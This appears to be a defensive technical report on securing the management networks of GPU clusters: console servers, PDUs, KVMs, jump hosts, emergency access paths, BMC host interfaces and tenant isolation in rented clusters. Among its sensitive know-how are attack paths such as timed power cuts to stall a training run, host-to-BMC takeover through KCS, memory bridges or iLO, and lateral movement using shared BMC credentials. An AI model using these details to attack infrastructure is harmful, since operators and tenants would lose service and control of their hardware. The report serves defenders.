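Console servers have serious software flaws too. BeyondMachines' *Critical Vulnerabilities in Lantronix EDS Series Allow Root-Level Takeover* describes eight flaws that CISA reported in two product families. Some let attackers bypass the login or run commands with full privileges. Moore confirmed 11 flaws in Lantronix products in 2026, the third most of the 31 vendors in his results.

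Spies have already attacked routers through a terminal server used to manage network devices. *Ghost in the Router* (Tse, Jozwiak and colleagues, 2025), from Google's incident-response company Mandiant, describes how UNC3886, an espionage group linked to China, installed backdoors on Juniper's MX routers. The group reached the routers from the terminal server and logged in with legitimate credentials, according to *Chinese Hackers Breach Juniper Networks* (The Hacker News, 2025). *China-linked APT UNC3886 targets EoL Juniper routers* (Paganini, 2025) reports that Mandiant also concluded the group was targeting TACACS+ servers, which check administrators' logins for network equipment.

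Juniper Networks, in *The RedPenguin Malware Incident* (2025), similarly concluded from the malware that the intruders had probably stolen a password first, because they needed full privileges and a way to log in. They also used a flaw in the router software, CVE-2025-21590. The routers ran versions that Juniper no longer supported, which made it harder to find out whether other flaws had played a part.

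"Terminal server" can mean a console server, or an ordinary server that administrators log in to before connecting to other machines. Mandiant's account therefore doesn't establish that the group used serial cables, although Juniper advises customers to guard console servers, among other things. The risk is the same either way, because an ACL has to allow connections from a terminal server and so wouldn't have blocked this one.

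The operator can still make a stolen console-server login less useful. The console server should accept connections only from the jump host, and each administrator's account should open only the ports that person needs. Each switch should require its own login, with a different password, and end idle sessions. The console server should also send its session records to a separate log server, since the backdoors on the Juniper routers included a script that turned off the routers' logging.

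### What remote power control could do to a training run

GPU servers have several power supplies, normally spread across more than one PDU, so an intruder usually has to control several PDUs to stop a server. This adds little protection if the PDUs share a password or an unpatched flaw. The three PDUs in a DGX Rubin NVL8 rack feed 64 GPUs.

Suppose a job on 9,216 GPUs saves a checkpoint every hour. A power cut at a random moment would waste half an hour of work on average, or 4,608 GPU-hours, plus the time to restart. An intruder who cut the power to one server every 50 minutes could stop the job from ever reaching its next checkpoint.

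The PDUs in the surrounding racks may be better targets for an attacker than those feeding the GPUs. They power the head nodes, storage systems and network switches, so turning off a few outlets there could stop every job at once. It could also cut power to the management switches, leaving engineers unable to turn the outlets back on remotely. For the same reason, an operator shouldn't plug a management switch into an outlet that can be controlled only through that switch.

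The eight power shelves in a GB200 rack can supply 33 kW each, or 264 kW in total. NVIDIA gives the heat output of an eight-rack block as 1.2 MW, which is at most 150 kW per rack. Five shelves could supply that, so an intruder would have to disable at least four to bring down a rack, assuming the shelves share the load equally. Lenovo lists firmware updates and power management among the functions of a shelf's controller, which administrators reach through a web page or Redfish.

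Installers can easily misconnect these shelves. The sockets at the back look like network ports, but they link the shelves to each other, carrying signals for sharing current and the "power brake", an emergency signal to reduce power use. Only the controller's port at the front belongs on the management network.

An intruder can also interfere with a job without cutting the power. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* explains how the company's power-management software, DPS, sets power limits for servers and individual GPUs through their BMCs. Anyone who took over DPS could slow the whole cluster, so the server that runs it needs as much protection as a head node.

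These are all interruptions of service, and a claim of physical damage needs separate evidence. A PDU can connect or disconnect the supply, but it can't raise the voltage, and its circuit breakers normally work without its software. Repeated cuts might corrupt files or wear out some components. The PDU flaws that researchers and manufacturers disclosed in 2026 concern control of the device, and none of the disclosures reports damage to connected equipment.

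Power shelves need more caution because their electronics regulate the voltage for the whole rack, so malicious firmware might be able to do more than turn them off. This is speculation, because Chen and Oswald's voltage experiment involved a server board, not a power shelf.

### Old protocols and unpatched power products

PDUs usually offer a web page, SSH and SNMP. SNMP can change settings as well as read them, so on many PDUs it can switch outlets on and off. SNMP versions 1 and 2 control access only with a "community string", a shared password that crosses the network unencrypted. Many products ship with the strings "public" for reading and "private" for making changes.

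Operators often leave such defaults in place. Moore found 11,761 management controllers that responded to a factory-default community string. He doesn't give a separate figure for PDUs, but they have the same weakness if nobody changes the string.

SNMP version 3 is safer than the older versions, but the operator must still replace any factory keys, because changing the web password may not change them. Moore found a Huawei server controller with a built-in version 3 key that gave full administrator access even after a password reset. If a PDU supports only the older versions, the operator should disable changes through SNMP and let only the monitoring server read from the PDU.

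Flaws in power products can be as serious as those in BMCs. ivision's *Three Steps To Unauthenticated Root* (2026) describes three in the firmware of Eaton's Tripp Lite LX series, which includes PDUs and battery backup units. The first lets anyone who can reach the web interface become an administrator and control the outlets. Combined with the other two, it gives an attacker full control of the device's operating system. ivision tested one PDU, which was too small to power a GPU server, but a similar unit could easily power a cluster's network equipment.

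Eaton won't fix these flaws. ivision reported them in January 2026, and Eaton ended support for the firmware on March 31. NVD's *CVE-2026-22621 Detail* labels one of them "Unsupported When Assigned", meaning the product had already lost support when the flaw received its number. ivision advises owners to turn off the web and SSH interfaces where they can, restrict access to a few trusted machines, and plan to replace the devices. It also tells them to assume that any machine that can reach the management interfaces can take full control. On a flat management network, those machines would include every BMC.

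Server Technology (2026) published a notice about its rack PDUs on July 28, the same day as Eaton's. The PDUs' file-transfer service ignored the limits on users' accounts, so anyone with a valid login could overwrite files on the PDU. Even a monitoring program's low-privilege login might be enough. Firmware version 4.3.14 fixes the flaw.

Moore found two other faults in power products. Every unit in one Eaton product line has the same private SSH key, so anyone who extracts the key from one can impersonate the others. APC's NMC3, a network card for power equipment, contains a leftover demonstration password that its login software accepts under certain conditions.

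Several years earlier, CISA's *Dataprobe iBoot-PDU (Update A)* (2022) warned of similar flaws that researchers had found in another PDU, which could let attackers run their own code without logging in. Operators can't assume that a device's software is safe because the device is simple.

### Why power equipment needs its own segment

If an intruder on a BMC could also reach the PDUs, they could cut power to other servers or stop engineers from using the outlets to restart a hung BMC. The router should therefore block all traffic between BMCs and power equipment, in both directions.

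A separate segment also makes it easier to give people only the access they need. Facilities staff may have to read power measurements or switch an outlet, but they don't need a server's remote console. With this separation, operators can keep any SNMP rules for older PDUs out of the BMC subnets.

NVIDIA's address plan puts PDUs and InfiniBand switches in the same block. An operator can improve on this by giving the switches a separate subnet. Power-shelf ports belong in the power segment even though the shelves sit among the compute trays. Putting them there requires only a different VLAN setting on the rack's management switch. Port isolation should also block traffic between the power devices.

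The cluster usually also connects to the building systems that control cooling, pumps and the electrical supply. In NVIDIA's design, the customer provides a building management system and connects it to NVIDIA's Mission Control software. The Mission Control manual lists measurements from power shelves and coolant distribution units.

Connecting building systems to the cluster's management network could put both at risk. Building systems often use old protocols without secure logins, and their owners can't easily replace them. LaSpina says more than half of industrial control systems still rely on serial protocols such as Modbus. An intruder could get into the management network through a poorly protected cooling controller, or use a stolen cluster login to interfere with the cooling.

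The safest connection is a small server between the two networks that collects measurements from each side and makes them available to the other. Firewalls should let each side reach that server but nothing beyond it. Measurements need only read access. If the building system must also shut down a rack, for example after a coolant leak, the operator should allow only that command, from one machine. Temperature limits and emergency shutoffs should keep working locally if the connection fails.

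### Network-attached keyboards and screens

An IP KVM is a device that plugs into a computer's video and USB ports and lets remote users view its screen and control its keyboard and mouse. Most GPU servers don't need one because their BMCs do the same job, but a technician may still attach one to a workstation, an older server or a machine with a broken BMC. Many IP KVMs can also present a virtual boot disk, so access to one gives control similar to that of a BMC's remote console.

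Eclypsium's *Your KVM is the Weak Link* (March 2026) reports nine flaws in four cheap KVM products. The worst, in the Angeet ES3, lets anyone on the network write files to the device without logging in, and it had no fix. JetKVM and Sipeed fixed the flaws in their products. Eclypsium wrote that GL.iNet had no plan to fix two of the four flaws in its product, but GL.iNet's *Security Advisories (Vulnerabilities and CVEs) April 15 2026* (2026) now lists version 1.8.2 as the fix for both.

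An encrypted disk stays unreadable without its key, so Eclypsium's claim that an intruder could get around disk encryption by booting the computer from other media is too strong.

runZero's *Out-of-Band, Part 1* graded six products on their security as of June 2025. PiKVM did well, with an A-minus, because nearly all its web functions require a login. TinyPilot got a C because its standard installation had no password and its free version couldn't require one. runZero gave Sipeed's NanoKVM an F and advised against using it. The later fix for Eclypsium's finding doesn't settle all of runZero's complaints, which included suspicious programs that the device downloaded at start-up.

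The small PiKVM and JetKVM devices were rare in large company networks. Older rack-mounted KVMs from Avocent and Raritan were about ten times as common as those two combined, so an operator is more likely to find one of them in a data center. A single rack-mounted unit may control many servers, so it needs the same protection as a console server.

Any IP KVM that an operator keeps should have an isolated port in its own subnet and accept connections only from the jump host. Eclypsium recommends a VPN such as Tailscale or WireGuard for remote access. That is sensible in a small office, but in a cluster, a VPN running on the KVM itself would create a path that bypasses the jump host, as would JetKVM's cloud service. The operator should turn off both functions and block the device's internet access.

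A cheap KVM may never be recorded in the equipment inventory. All six KVM products that runZero examined appear to the server as USB devices, usually with recognizable names or identification numbers. An alert for new USB keyboards and displays can therefore reveal an unrecorded KVM, even one that connects wirelessly rather than through a management switch.

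## Who and what should be able to reach the network, and by which path?

Only a handful of servers and the administrators who look after the hardware need to reach the management network. Administrators should enter through a jump host, with a login that requires more than a password, and each server should reach only the controllers it manages. The operator also needs an emergency path that works when the company's main network or login service has failed, because that may be when engineers most need the controllers.

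### An administrator's session from start to finish

Suppose an engineer working from home has to restart a hung GPU server. They start on a managed workstation, a laptop that the company configures and updates. They can't use a personal computer, because it may already carry malware. For a physically separate network, NSA wants administrators' workstations to connect to nothing else, so they can't be used for email or web browsing. An engineer at home can't plug into the management network, but the company can get much of the same benefit by issuing a second laptop that connects only to the VPN.

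The VPN encrypts traffic between the laptop and a gateway at the company's edge, so nobody on the home network or the internet can read the session. The jump host sits behind the gateway and needs no public address. Cisco recommends a dedicated firewall and VPN for engineering and operations staff where feasible, with a separate range of addresses for each job role. The firewall can then let the hardware team's range reach the jump host and block a salesperson who has a valid VPN account. Cisco also recommends filters that stop VPN users from connecting to one another, so that an infected laptop can't attack an administrator's.

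An access proxy can replace the VPN. A VPN gives the laptop an address on the company's network, from which it can try to reach every machine the firewall permits. The proxy checks the user and the device, then opens a connection to one named service, so malware on the laptop has much less to attack.

Both kinds of gateway face the internet, so attackers target them directly. In a joint fact sheet, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warn that state-backed hackers enter networks through VPN gateways and firewalls that vendors no longer support. An intruder who takes over a gateway may also capture passwords as people type them. The jump host therefore needs its own login check, even for connections that come through the VPN.

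That check should require a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone or a hardware security key. A fake login page can collect a code and use it within seconds, and NSA's *Mitigation Strategies for Edge Devices* calls for methods that resist such phishing. A security key does, because its response works only for the genuine site's address. Many BMCs accept a password alone, so the jump host is the last place where the operator can require a second proof from everyone.

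The engineer opens the server's BMC from the jump host. The ACL on the BMC's switch port lets administrators in only from the jump host's address, so the laptop can't send packets directly to the BMC. However, many jump hosts can be set to relay network connections, which bypasses this protection. Administrators like relaying because it lets them open the BMC's web page in their laptop's browser, but malware on the laptop can use the same relay to attack a flaw in the BMC's login. The operator should turn relaying off and run the browser on the jump host, so that only keystrokes, mouse movements and screen images pass between the laptop and the jump host.

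An on-call engineer who needs to restart a server should get access only to that server. The switches can't enforce this because every administrator's traffic comes from the same jump host, so the jump host's software has to control which devices each person can access. Cisco describes such limited, temporary access for outside vendors, and it suits employees too. For example, the engineer could request access to one server, get it for an hour and then lose it automatically.

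The jump host also records the session. According to Cisco, a jump host can log session recordings, commands and file transfers. After an intrusion, a recording shows who used a shared BMC account and which settings need to be undone. NSA tells operators to check logs for unauthorized logins and restarts. In a GPU cluster, someone has to compare the restarts with repair tickets and job records, and investigate any that these don't explain.

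An intruder who controls the engineer's laptop can wait for the engineer to log in and then type commands into the open session. A second proof of identity doesn't prevent this, and only the one-server limit contains the damage.

Some network engineers doubt that these measures are worth the time and money. In a December 2025 discussion on the NANOG mailing list, ytti complained that nobody asks whether a defense costs more than the losses it prevents, and called BMC security unimportant. The complaint about measurement is fair, and few operators could answer it with figures. But a pair of jump hosts requires only two modest servers and adds perhaps a minute to each login, which is a small burden given that the controllers command every server in the cluster. Recording video of every session is harder to justify for a small team.

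### The servers that need access

Programs make most of the connections to the controllers. They run all day and can't tap a security key, so the operator has to limit them by address, account and time.

| Server | What it does | Privileges it needs | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head node | Switches servers on and off, selects network start-up | Power and boot control | Always |
| Provisioning server | Attaches installation images | Virtual media, power and boot control | During installation |
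| Firmware update server | Installs BMC and UEFI firmware | Usually administrator | During planned maintenance |
| Telemetry collector | Reads temperatures, power use and faults | Read-only | Always |

Giving all four the same administrator account would save work but let an intruder who took over the telemetry collector install firmware. The head node probably doesn't need administrator rights either, because the IPMI operator level is usually enough for power and boot control. The firmware update server does need high privileges, but an ACL can block it between maintenance periods.

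The telemetry collector also poses a problem because people on the in-band network want to see its data. If their dashboard queries the collector directly, the collector has to accept connections from the in-band network, which makes it a possible way into the management network. It is safer for the collector to send its readings to a database on the in-band side and for the dashboard to query that database. The firewall then only has to allow connections out of the management network. An intruder who took over the database could falsify the readings but couldn't open a connection back to the collector.

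### How a head node joins the two networks

A head node usually has an interface on each network, so it can provide a path between them even if it never forwards a packet. Anyone who can run programs on it can open a new connection from its out-of-band interface to any BMC, and the ACLs will permit it because it comes from the head node.

In NVIDIA's deployment guide for its DGX B200 servers, installers log in to the head node remotely with full administrator rights, download updates to it, and use it to request a license over the internet, though NVIDIA also provides an offline licensing procedure. A single command on the head node then restarts every compute server. In the guide's example for Dell hardware, installers turn off Secure Boot before they install the head node's software. An operator can tighten much of this later, but a machine with internet access, remote administrator logins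 and a route to every BMC is an obvious target.

NVIDIA also permits the head nodes to reach the BMCs indirectly, through the customer's own network. The customer's routers are then on the path and need ACLs as strict as the cluster's.

An intruder on the head node can already reinstall every server's operating system over the in-band network. If the head node can also reach the BMCs, the intruder can lock administrators out of them and change their accounts and firmware, and those changes persist when the operator reinstalls the servers. Blocking the head node from reaching the BMCs won't protect running jobs, but it leaves the operator with BMCs they can still use to rebuild the cluster.

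### A narrow gateway to the controllers

A management gateway is a small server or proxy that sends commands to the BMCs on the head node's behalf. To restart a server, for example, the head node sends the gateway a request. The gateway checks that the head node is allowed to make the request, logs it, and sends the command using a BMC password that the head node does not have. The BMCs' ACLs then list the gateway instead of the head node.

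Redfish suits this arrangement because its functions have separate web addresses, so the gateway can allow requests to read sensors, change the power state or choose the next boot device, and refuse requests to create accounts, update firmware or use virtual media. The gateway should also build each BMC request from scratch, because a proxy that forwarded the head node's request unchanged could pass on a forged one, such as an attack on the AMI flaw CVE-2024-54085.

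An intruder on the head node could still switch servers off through the gateway, but the operator can limit how many per minute. At 20 servers a minute, switching off the 144 compute trays in eight GB200 racks would take about seven minutes, long enough for an alarm to reach someone. A synchronized job would still fail, but other tenants' jobs on the remaining servers could survive.

A gateway also takes work to set up. Cluster software normally contacts the BMCs directly, so the operator needs either a proxy that responds like a BMC or software that can run a custom power script. Redfish addresses vary between vendors, so the operator has to test the list of permitted requests on every server model. The operator also needs a second gateway, because the head nodes can't control power if the only one fails. Because the gateway holds the passwords to all the BMCs, it should run nothing else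 and accept no user logins.

The operator of a small cluster may decide against a gateway. They can still move firmware updates to another machine and give users a separate login server, so that only administrators have accounts on the head node.

### Login and logging services that serve both networks

Strict ACLs lose much of their value if the jump host and the users' servers check passwords with the same login server. NSA calls a service that both networks share a "hop point". An intruder who has taken over a user's machine on the in-band network can attack the login server, which accepts connections from that machine. If the attack succeeds, the intruder can connect from the login server to the management network, or give themselves an administrator's account and enter through the jump host.

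NSA's example is "Pass-the-Hash", in which the intruder logs in with a stolen password hash without learning the password. Some login protocols accept the hash as proof of identity, so a long password doesn't prevent the attack.

A shared log server carries a similar risk. It accepts messages from every machine in the cluster, so an intruder on a GPU server could take it over by exploiting a flaw in how it processes those messages. Shared backup and update servers can also join the networks this way. NSA gives this warning about networks that share switches, but a server connected to two physically separate networks joins them just as effectively.

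Cisco recommends linking the VPN to a central identity system such as Microsoft's Active Directory, with a separate group for each role. It also mentions linking the jump host to that system as an option. Central identity also improves security, because a forgotten account in a separate directory could stay open for years after an engineer leaves.

An operator can keep most of this benefit by using the central system for the VPN and a small separate directory for the jump host and the devices behind it. Disabling a departed engineer's central account then blocks their VPN access at once, even if somebody forgets to remove their account from the second directory. An intruder who takes over the central system can get through the VPN but has no account on the jump host. The separation isn't complete, because the intruder may still be able to use the central system to install software on administrators'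 laptops. The second directory needs upkeep, but a list of a dozen administrators is short enough to check during the monthly review of VPN accounts that Cisco recommends.

Logs can leave the management network the same way telemetry does. A log server inside it collects them and sends copies to the company's monitoring system, which isn't permitted to open connections back in.

### When the main network or login service is down

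On July 8, 2022, staff at Rogers, a Canadian phone and internet company, deleted a filter from some routers' configuration during an upgrade. Routing information flooded the core routers, which crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and full recovery took about 26 hours.

Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for Canada's telecommunications regulator, explains why the repair was so slow. The management network ran over the same core, so remote engineers lost access to it when the core failed, and the network operations center had no link from another carrier. Engineers also lost the company's VPN, according to IT World Canada. Staff had to travel to the routers. At first they couldn't read the error logs, and they needed about 14 hours to find the cause.

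Rogers' employees also relied on Rogers phones. IT World Canada reports that some kept working by using competitors' SIM cards, which a 2015 agreement between the carriers allowed. Xona Partners found that too few people had these cards and that poor communication slowed the response. Rogers has since built a physically and logically separate management network and added backup links from other carriers. The regulator, the CRTC, wrote in its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) that Rogers had confirmed carrying out all the recommended measures.

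Facebook's outage of October 2021 also began with routine maintenance. A command meant to measure spare capacity disconnected the backbone, and a bug kept an audit tool from blocking it. In its account, Facebook doesn't explain why the out-of-band network failed at the same time. Engineers had to travel to the data centers, where building security and routers that were hard to modify by hand delayed them further. The company considered stronger daily security worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That tradeoff is reasonable for doors and routers, but a working out-of-band path would have made many of those trips unnecessary.

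Facebook then restored its services gradually. Power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts, and reversing those drops suddenly could have put electrical systems at risk. An operator who uses BMCs to restart a large GPU cluster should also bring the racks back in stages.

The table lists what engineers could lose in such an outage and what the operator can prepare.

| What has failed | What engineers lose | What to prepare |
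|---|---|---|
| Central login service | The VPN, and the jump host if it uses the same service | Emergency accounts that the gateway and jump host check locally |
| Name service (DNS) | Tools that find devices by name | A list of addresses on the jump host and on paper |
| Main internet link | Remote access to the site | A second link from an independent carrier |
| Jump host | Access to the controllers | A second jump host |
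| Company phones and chat | Contact with one another | SIM cards from another carrier |

Because the central service can't revoke an emergency account, the operator should keep the account's password and a registered security key in a safe, raise an alarm whenever someone uses the account, and change the password after each use. The system must be able to send the alarm over the emergency link, or nobody will receive it during an outage.

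A second carrier helps only if it doesn't depend on the first. Other internet providers lost service in the Rogers outage because they relied on Rogers' network, according to Xona Partners. Cisco advises that no two management links share a single point of failure, so the operator needs to find out who owns each cable and where it runs.

A cellular modem avoids the building's cables and is fast enough for text consoles and power commands. Xona Partners also suggests low-orbit satellite links for remote sites. A modem becomes dangerous if an engineer connects it directly to a console server and gives it a public address protected only by a password. An intruder could then bypass the VPN, the second authentication factor and the jump host. Staff might not notice because they rarely use the link.

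The modem should connect to its own small VPN gateway, which requires a security key and allows access only to the jump host. It is usually better to leave the modem on, with regular updates and a weekly test, than to turn it off between emergencies. If it is off, somebody may have to visit the site to turn it on, and nobody will know if it has broken.

Operators also need to rehearse a complete failure. Facebook had long practiced losing a service, a data center or a whole region, but never its global backbone. To rehearse this in a GPU cluster, an engineer outside the building could try to restart a spare server while a colleague blocks the engineer's laptop from using the main link and the central login service.

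### CISA's rule on interfaces that the internet can reach

CISA's Binding Operational Directive 23-02, issued on June 13, 2023, prohibits exposed management interfaces at US civilian agencies. It covers routers, switches, firewalls and similar equipment, along with server controllers such as HPE's iLO and Dell's iDRAC. It also covers serial ports if a console server exposes them. It doesn't list PDUs, although operators have just as much reason to hide them.

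An agency that finds one of these interfaces on the internet has 14 days to move it to an internal network or put a separate system in front of it that decides who may connect. CISA prefers the separate system, and its implementation guidance gives an access proxy as an example. A BMC's own login page doesn't meet the requirement, because the check has to happen outside the device so that it still works when the management interface has a flaw.

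The directive's minimum is low for a GPU cluster. CISA recommends an isolated management network but also accepts an interface reachable from anywhere on the company's internal network. A flat management VLAN open to every office computer would comply, as long as nobody could reach it from the internet.

The directive generally doesn't bind private companies, but it covers systems they host for civilian agencies. FedRAMP (2023), the US program that approves cloud services for federal use, issued guidance on the directive two days after CISA published it. CISA says the directive usually covers devices in rented infrastructure but exempts the web portals customers use to manage cloud services. The directive also excludes national security systems.

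BOD 23-02 is very probably still in force. In September 2025, CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives* page listed it without marking it revoked, though the page marked two older directives that way. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews* reports that CISA retired ten directives in January 2026, but those were emergency directives, a separate series. In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a new directive on security updates that reworked two others, BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01.

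Compliance is less certain. Two weeks after the directive appeared, Paganini (2023) reported that a scan by the security company Censys had found hundreds of devices in federal networks with internet-exposed management interfaces. It was premature of Paganini to call these devices clearly noncompliant, because the 14 days start only when CISA notifies an agency or the agency finds the interface itself.

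*Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that 88 of 102 agencies missed the June 2025 deadline for a different CISA directive, on cloud security settings, and that 78 still didn't comply in February 2026. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that CISA lacks the authority to make agencies carry out its binding directives fully and on time. A company renting GPU servers therefore shouldn't assume that a provider's controllers are off the internet because the provider has federal customers, and should ask for the results of a recent external scan.

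## How can a server or a tenant inside the cluster reach the management network?

A server's main processors and its BMC share a circuit board and exchange data directly. Someone with administrator rights on the server's operating system can often use this connection to take over the BMC without a BMC password or any traffic through a switch. An outside scan for internet-exposed BMCs won't detect this path, and a firewall that keeps most of the cluster away from the BMC won't block it. Because the BMC has its own cable into the management network, the attacker may then be able to attack other controllers from inside the firewall.

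### The channels between a server and its BMC

Monitoring agents in a server's operating system read temperatures from the BMC, installers set its network address, and update tools load new firmware. Manufacturers provide host interfaces to the BMC for these ordinary tasks, and most servers have more than one.

The oldest route is the system interface, part of the IPMI standard. The operating system writes a command into a small set of hardware registers, and the BMC reads it and leaves a reply. Many manuals call the interface KCS (keyboard controller style), after its most common form. An IPMI login over the network opens a session tied to an account, but the system interface has no sessions and so, as Eclypsium points out, cannot authenticate the sender. Moore found that OpenBMC gives administrator rights to every command that arrives this way. A program with full rights on the server can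 use the interface to add a BMC account, change a password or install firmware.

This does little harm to a company that runs both the operating system and the BMC, and it gives the company a way to reset a forgotten BMC password. It becomes a problem when the person who runs the operating system shouldn't control the hardware.

Many servers also contain a private network between the operating system and the BMC, often over an internal USB connection. It uses link-local addresses, which work only on that link, so the traffic never reaches a switch that could filter it. The BMC's web and Redfish interfaces normally require a login on this network too, but Redfish provides for a bootstrap account that software on the server can use to configure the BMC. Lenovo uses one for its configuration tool and offers a setting that restricts the account's privileges.

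HPE's iLO controllers have their own vendor channel to the server. The firmware checks where a request came from instead of who sent it, so a program with full rights on the server gets administrator access to Redfish without a password. HPE ships this automatic login as a feature. The evidence for it comes from iLO 4 firmware, so owners of newer HPE servers would need to test their own models. On iLO 4, Moore's team also read the controller's factory password from the server's operating system.

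Memory bridges in ASPEED's BMC chips let the server read and write the BMC's memory. These requests bypass the BMC's software, so they need no password. The firmware's only defence is to switch the bridges off. The weakness, CVE-2019-6260, became public in January 2019, but affected products shipped for years afterwards. Moore lists the AST2400 and AST2500 as shipping with the bridges enabled. In his second presentation, he adds the newer AST2600 and warns that the BMC's security settings can later be cleared.

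| Channel | What an administrator of the server can do | BMC password needed |
|---|---|---|
| System interface | Add accounts, change passwords, install firmware | No |
| Internal network link | Use the BMC's web and Redfish interfaces | Usually, unless a bootstrap account is available |
| HPE's vendor channel | Administer the BMC through Redfish | No |
| ASPEED memory bridges | Read and change the BMC's memory | No |

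The BMC also identifies and manages network cards, power supplies and GPUs over a bus. Any component on the bus can communicate with the BMC without proving its identity, and Moore found errors in how BMC firmware handles the lengths that components report. A tenant who had replaced the firmware on a network card could try to attack the BMC from the card. That takes more skill than using the system interface, but turning off the host interfaces wouldn't prevent it.

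### How one server can lead to the others

The announcement of Moore's DEF CON talk describes an attack that goes from a compromised server to its BMC, then onto the management VLAN, then to other BMCs that accept the same password. The intruder then uses those BMCs' consoles and virtual boot media to take over their servers.

To attack other BMCs from the first one, an intruder has to run their own program on it, because a BMC's normal menus don't let even an administrator send arbitrary traffic to other machines. One way is to install modified firmware. Eclypsium wrote in 2019 that the only barrier was a check of the firmware's cryptographic signature, which some BMCs lacked and malware could bypass on others because of flaws. The memory bridges are a way around the check. Moore's team completed some steps on some controllers but only partly on others.

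Once the program is running, it can read any IPMI passwords the BMC stores and try them elsewhere. According to NVIDIA's *BMC and Out-of-Band Setup*, NVIDIA Infra Controller (NICo), software for renting out whole servers, applies the same host BMC credential to all the servers' BMCs. A single stolen password could therefore open every one. Where passwords differ, the intruder can still look for login flaws.

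Port isolation can't block the path from a server to its own BMC, but it can stop a hijacked BMC from reaching other controllers. The claim in the talk's announcement that network segmentation "means nothing when the bridge is a PCIe bus" is therefore true only of the server's path to its own BMC. runZero words its advisory more carefully, writing that the flaws "may enable network segmentation bypasses".

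### When the BMC uses the server's network port

A BMC on a shared network port sends its traffic to the server's network card over NC-SI, a connection on the board. The card uses hardware addresses and VLAN numbers to separate the BMC's traffic from the server's, but one cable carries both to one switch port. The ACL for that port was probably written for the server, so if it allows web and SSH connections to the server, it may also allow them to the BMC.

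Sharing a network cable with the server can put the BMC on the in-band network or even a tenant's network, where the management network's rules don't apply. The operator can give the BMC's traffic a separate VLAN on the shared cable, but every switch port connected to a shared cable then needs the right settings for both the BMC's traffic and the server's.

Letting the BMC share a network port with the host saves a cable and a switch port for each server, and some operators want it. A feature request at Red Hat lists Dell, HPE, Intel, Lenovo and NVIDIA among the vendors that offer it. A serious drawback, according to the request, is that the BMC can go down when cluster software powers off the server, so the operator can't use it to switch the server back on.

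A BMC with a dedicated cable can also end up on the shared port by accident. Many boards have a failover mode, which moves the BMC to the server's network card when the dedicated port has no connection. Citrix's *Specify the port for IPMI BMC failover* and One Identity's *IPMI failover settings* both describe appliances that ship with failover on. HPE's *Check the BMC Failover Mode*, written for Cray supercomputers, gives the same default for Gigabyte BMCs. It warns that administrators must turn failover off again after an upgrade or a factory reset, because otherwise a BMC may request an address on the wrong subnet and then be unable to get one on the right subnet.

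Choosing "dedicated" in the menu may not be enough. Lenovo's *Network Settings* lists a separate failover rule that applies only when the dedicated port is selected, and the operator has to set it to "None". Installing new hardware can also change which port the BMC uses. Intel's *How to Make Sure That the BMC Dedicated LAN Port Is Used* covers a BMC that moved to an add-in network card after someone installed one.

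A technician who unplugs the wrong cable could therefore expose one BMC, and a management switch that loses power could expose every BMC in a rack. An intruder can also change the port deliberately with an IPMI command, which Moore found requires administrator rights on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco controllers but only operator rights on Huawei's. A tenant who gets administrator rights through the system interface could move the BMC to the shared port, return the server, and try to reach the BMC later over the ordinary network.

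### What tests of rented GPU clusters found

On a company's own cluster, an outsider has to break into a server and gain full rights before using these channels. A tenant who rents a whole (bare-metal) server gets those rights with the machine.

SemiAnalysis, a research company that rates GPU cloud providers, tested some of these services between April and July 2026. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) report extensive tests of 32 clusters from 25 providers in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*. (A neocloud is a company that mainly rents out GPUs.) They found several ways to see information about other tenants, including through BMC networks that providers had left open.

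They give no count for the open BMC networks, so their results can't show how common the problem is. They also don't report logging in to another tenant's BMC. In the most serious attack they demonstrated, they went through a shared Kubernetes system, which runs containers across many servers, to run code on the machines of a second tenant account that they owned. Even so, a tenant who can reach other BMCs can try to guess their IPMI passwords or look for login flaws, so providers should treat an open BMC network as a serious failure.

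The 25 providers had agreed to supply clusters for testing, so they aren't a random sample. SemiAnalysis told all of them what it had found and, before publishing, either checked each fix or received written confirmation of it. The results describe the clusters before those fixes.

If a provider puts tenants in virtual machines instead of giving them the server's own operating system, a tenant normally has to escape the virtual machine before reaching the server's BMC. Containers isolate tenants less strongly because they share the operating system beneath them. At several providers, Nanos and colleagues used a known flaw in NVIDIA's container software to escape and gain full rights on the machine underneath. That machine was itself virtual, and they didn't try to go further. On a physical server, those rights could have given them access to its host interfaces too.

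The largest AI companies often want bare metal, so providers can't rely on virtual machines for every customer. These companies also give the provider little access to the systems they rent, so the provider has to close the host interfaces before handing over the server.

### The DPU as another way in

A BlueField DPU can enforce the network rules that keep tenants apart, and its management port connects to the out-of-band network. A link called RShim lets the server's operating system access the DPU's Arm processor, restart it and install a complete new system on it. This is convenient for an operator who controls both the server and the DPU, but on a rented server it can give the tenant control of the DPU that enforces those rules.

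NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* explains how to limit this. The table includes SuperNICs, which are BlueField cards that ship as network adapters with their processors inactive.

| Mode | DPU's processor | Server's administrator | Default for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC mode | Inactive on BlueField-3 | Trusted | BlueField-3 SuperNICs |
| DPU mode | Active | Trusted | BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 DPUs |
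| DPU mode with zero trust | Active | Restricted | None |

Nanos and colleagues point out that the person NVIDIA trusts by default is often the tenant the provider needs to isolate. They found an open RShim path on at least one host in early tests, which covered "only a handful of providers" rather than all 25.

A tenant who took over the DPU might not need the server's BMC to enter the management network. NVIDIA's NICo assigns two addresses to the DPU's single copper management port, one for the DPU's Arm system and one for its BMC. An intruder on the Arm system could therefore send traffic straight to the management switch, though SemiAnalysis doesn't report trying this. The DPU's BMC can stop the Arm system from using the port, but NICo needs that connection for its own management traffic, so operators who use NICo have to rely on ACLs and port isolation instead.

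### What one tenant can leave for the next

In research published in February 2019, Eclypsium tested whether changes to a BMC survived when a customer returned a rented server. The researchers rented a Supermicro machine from IBM's SoftLayer cloud service and recorded its serial numbers. They then installed BMC firmware with one bit changed in a comment, which didn't affect how it worked, and added a BMC account with administrator rights.

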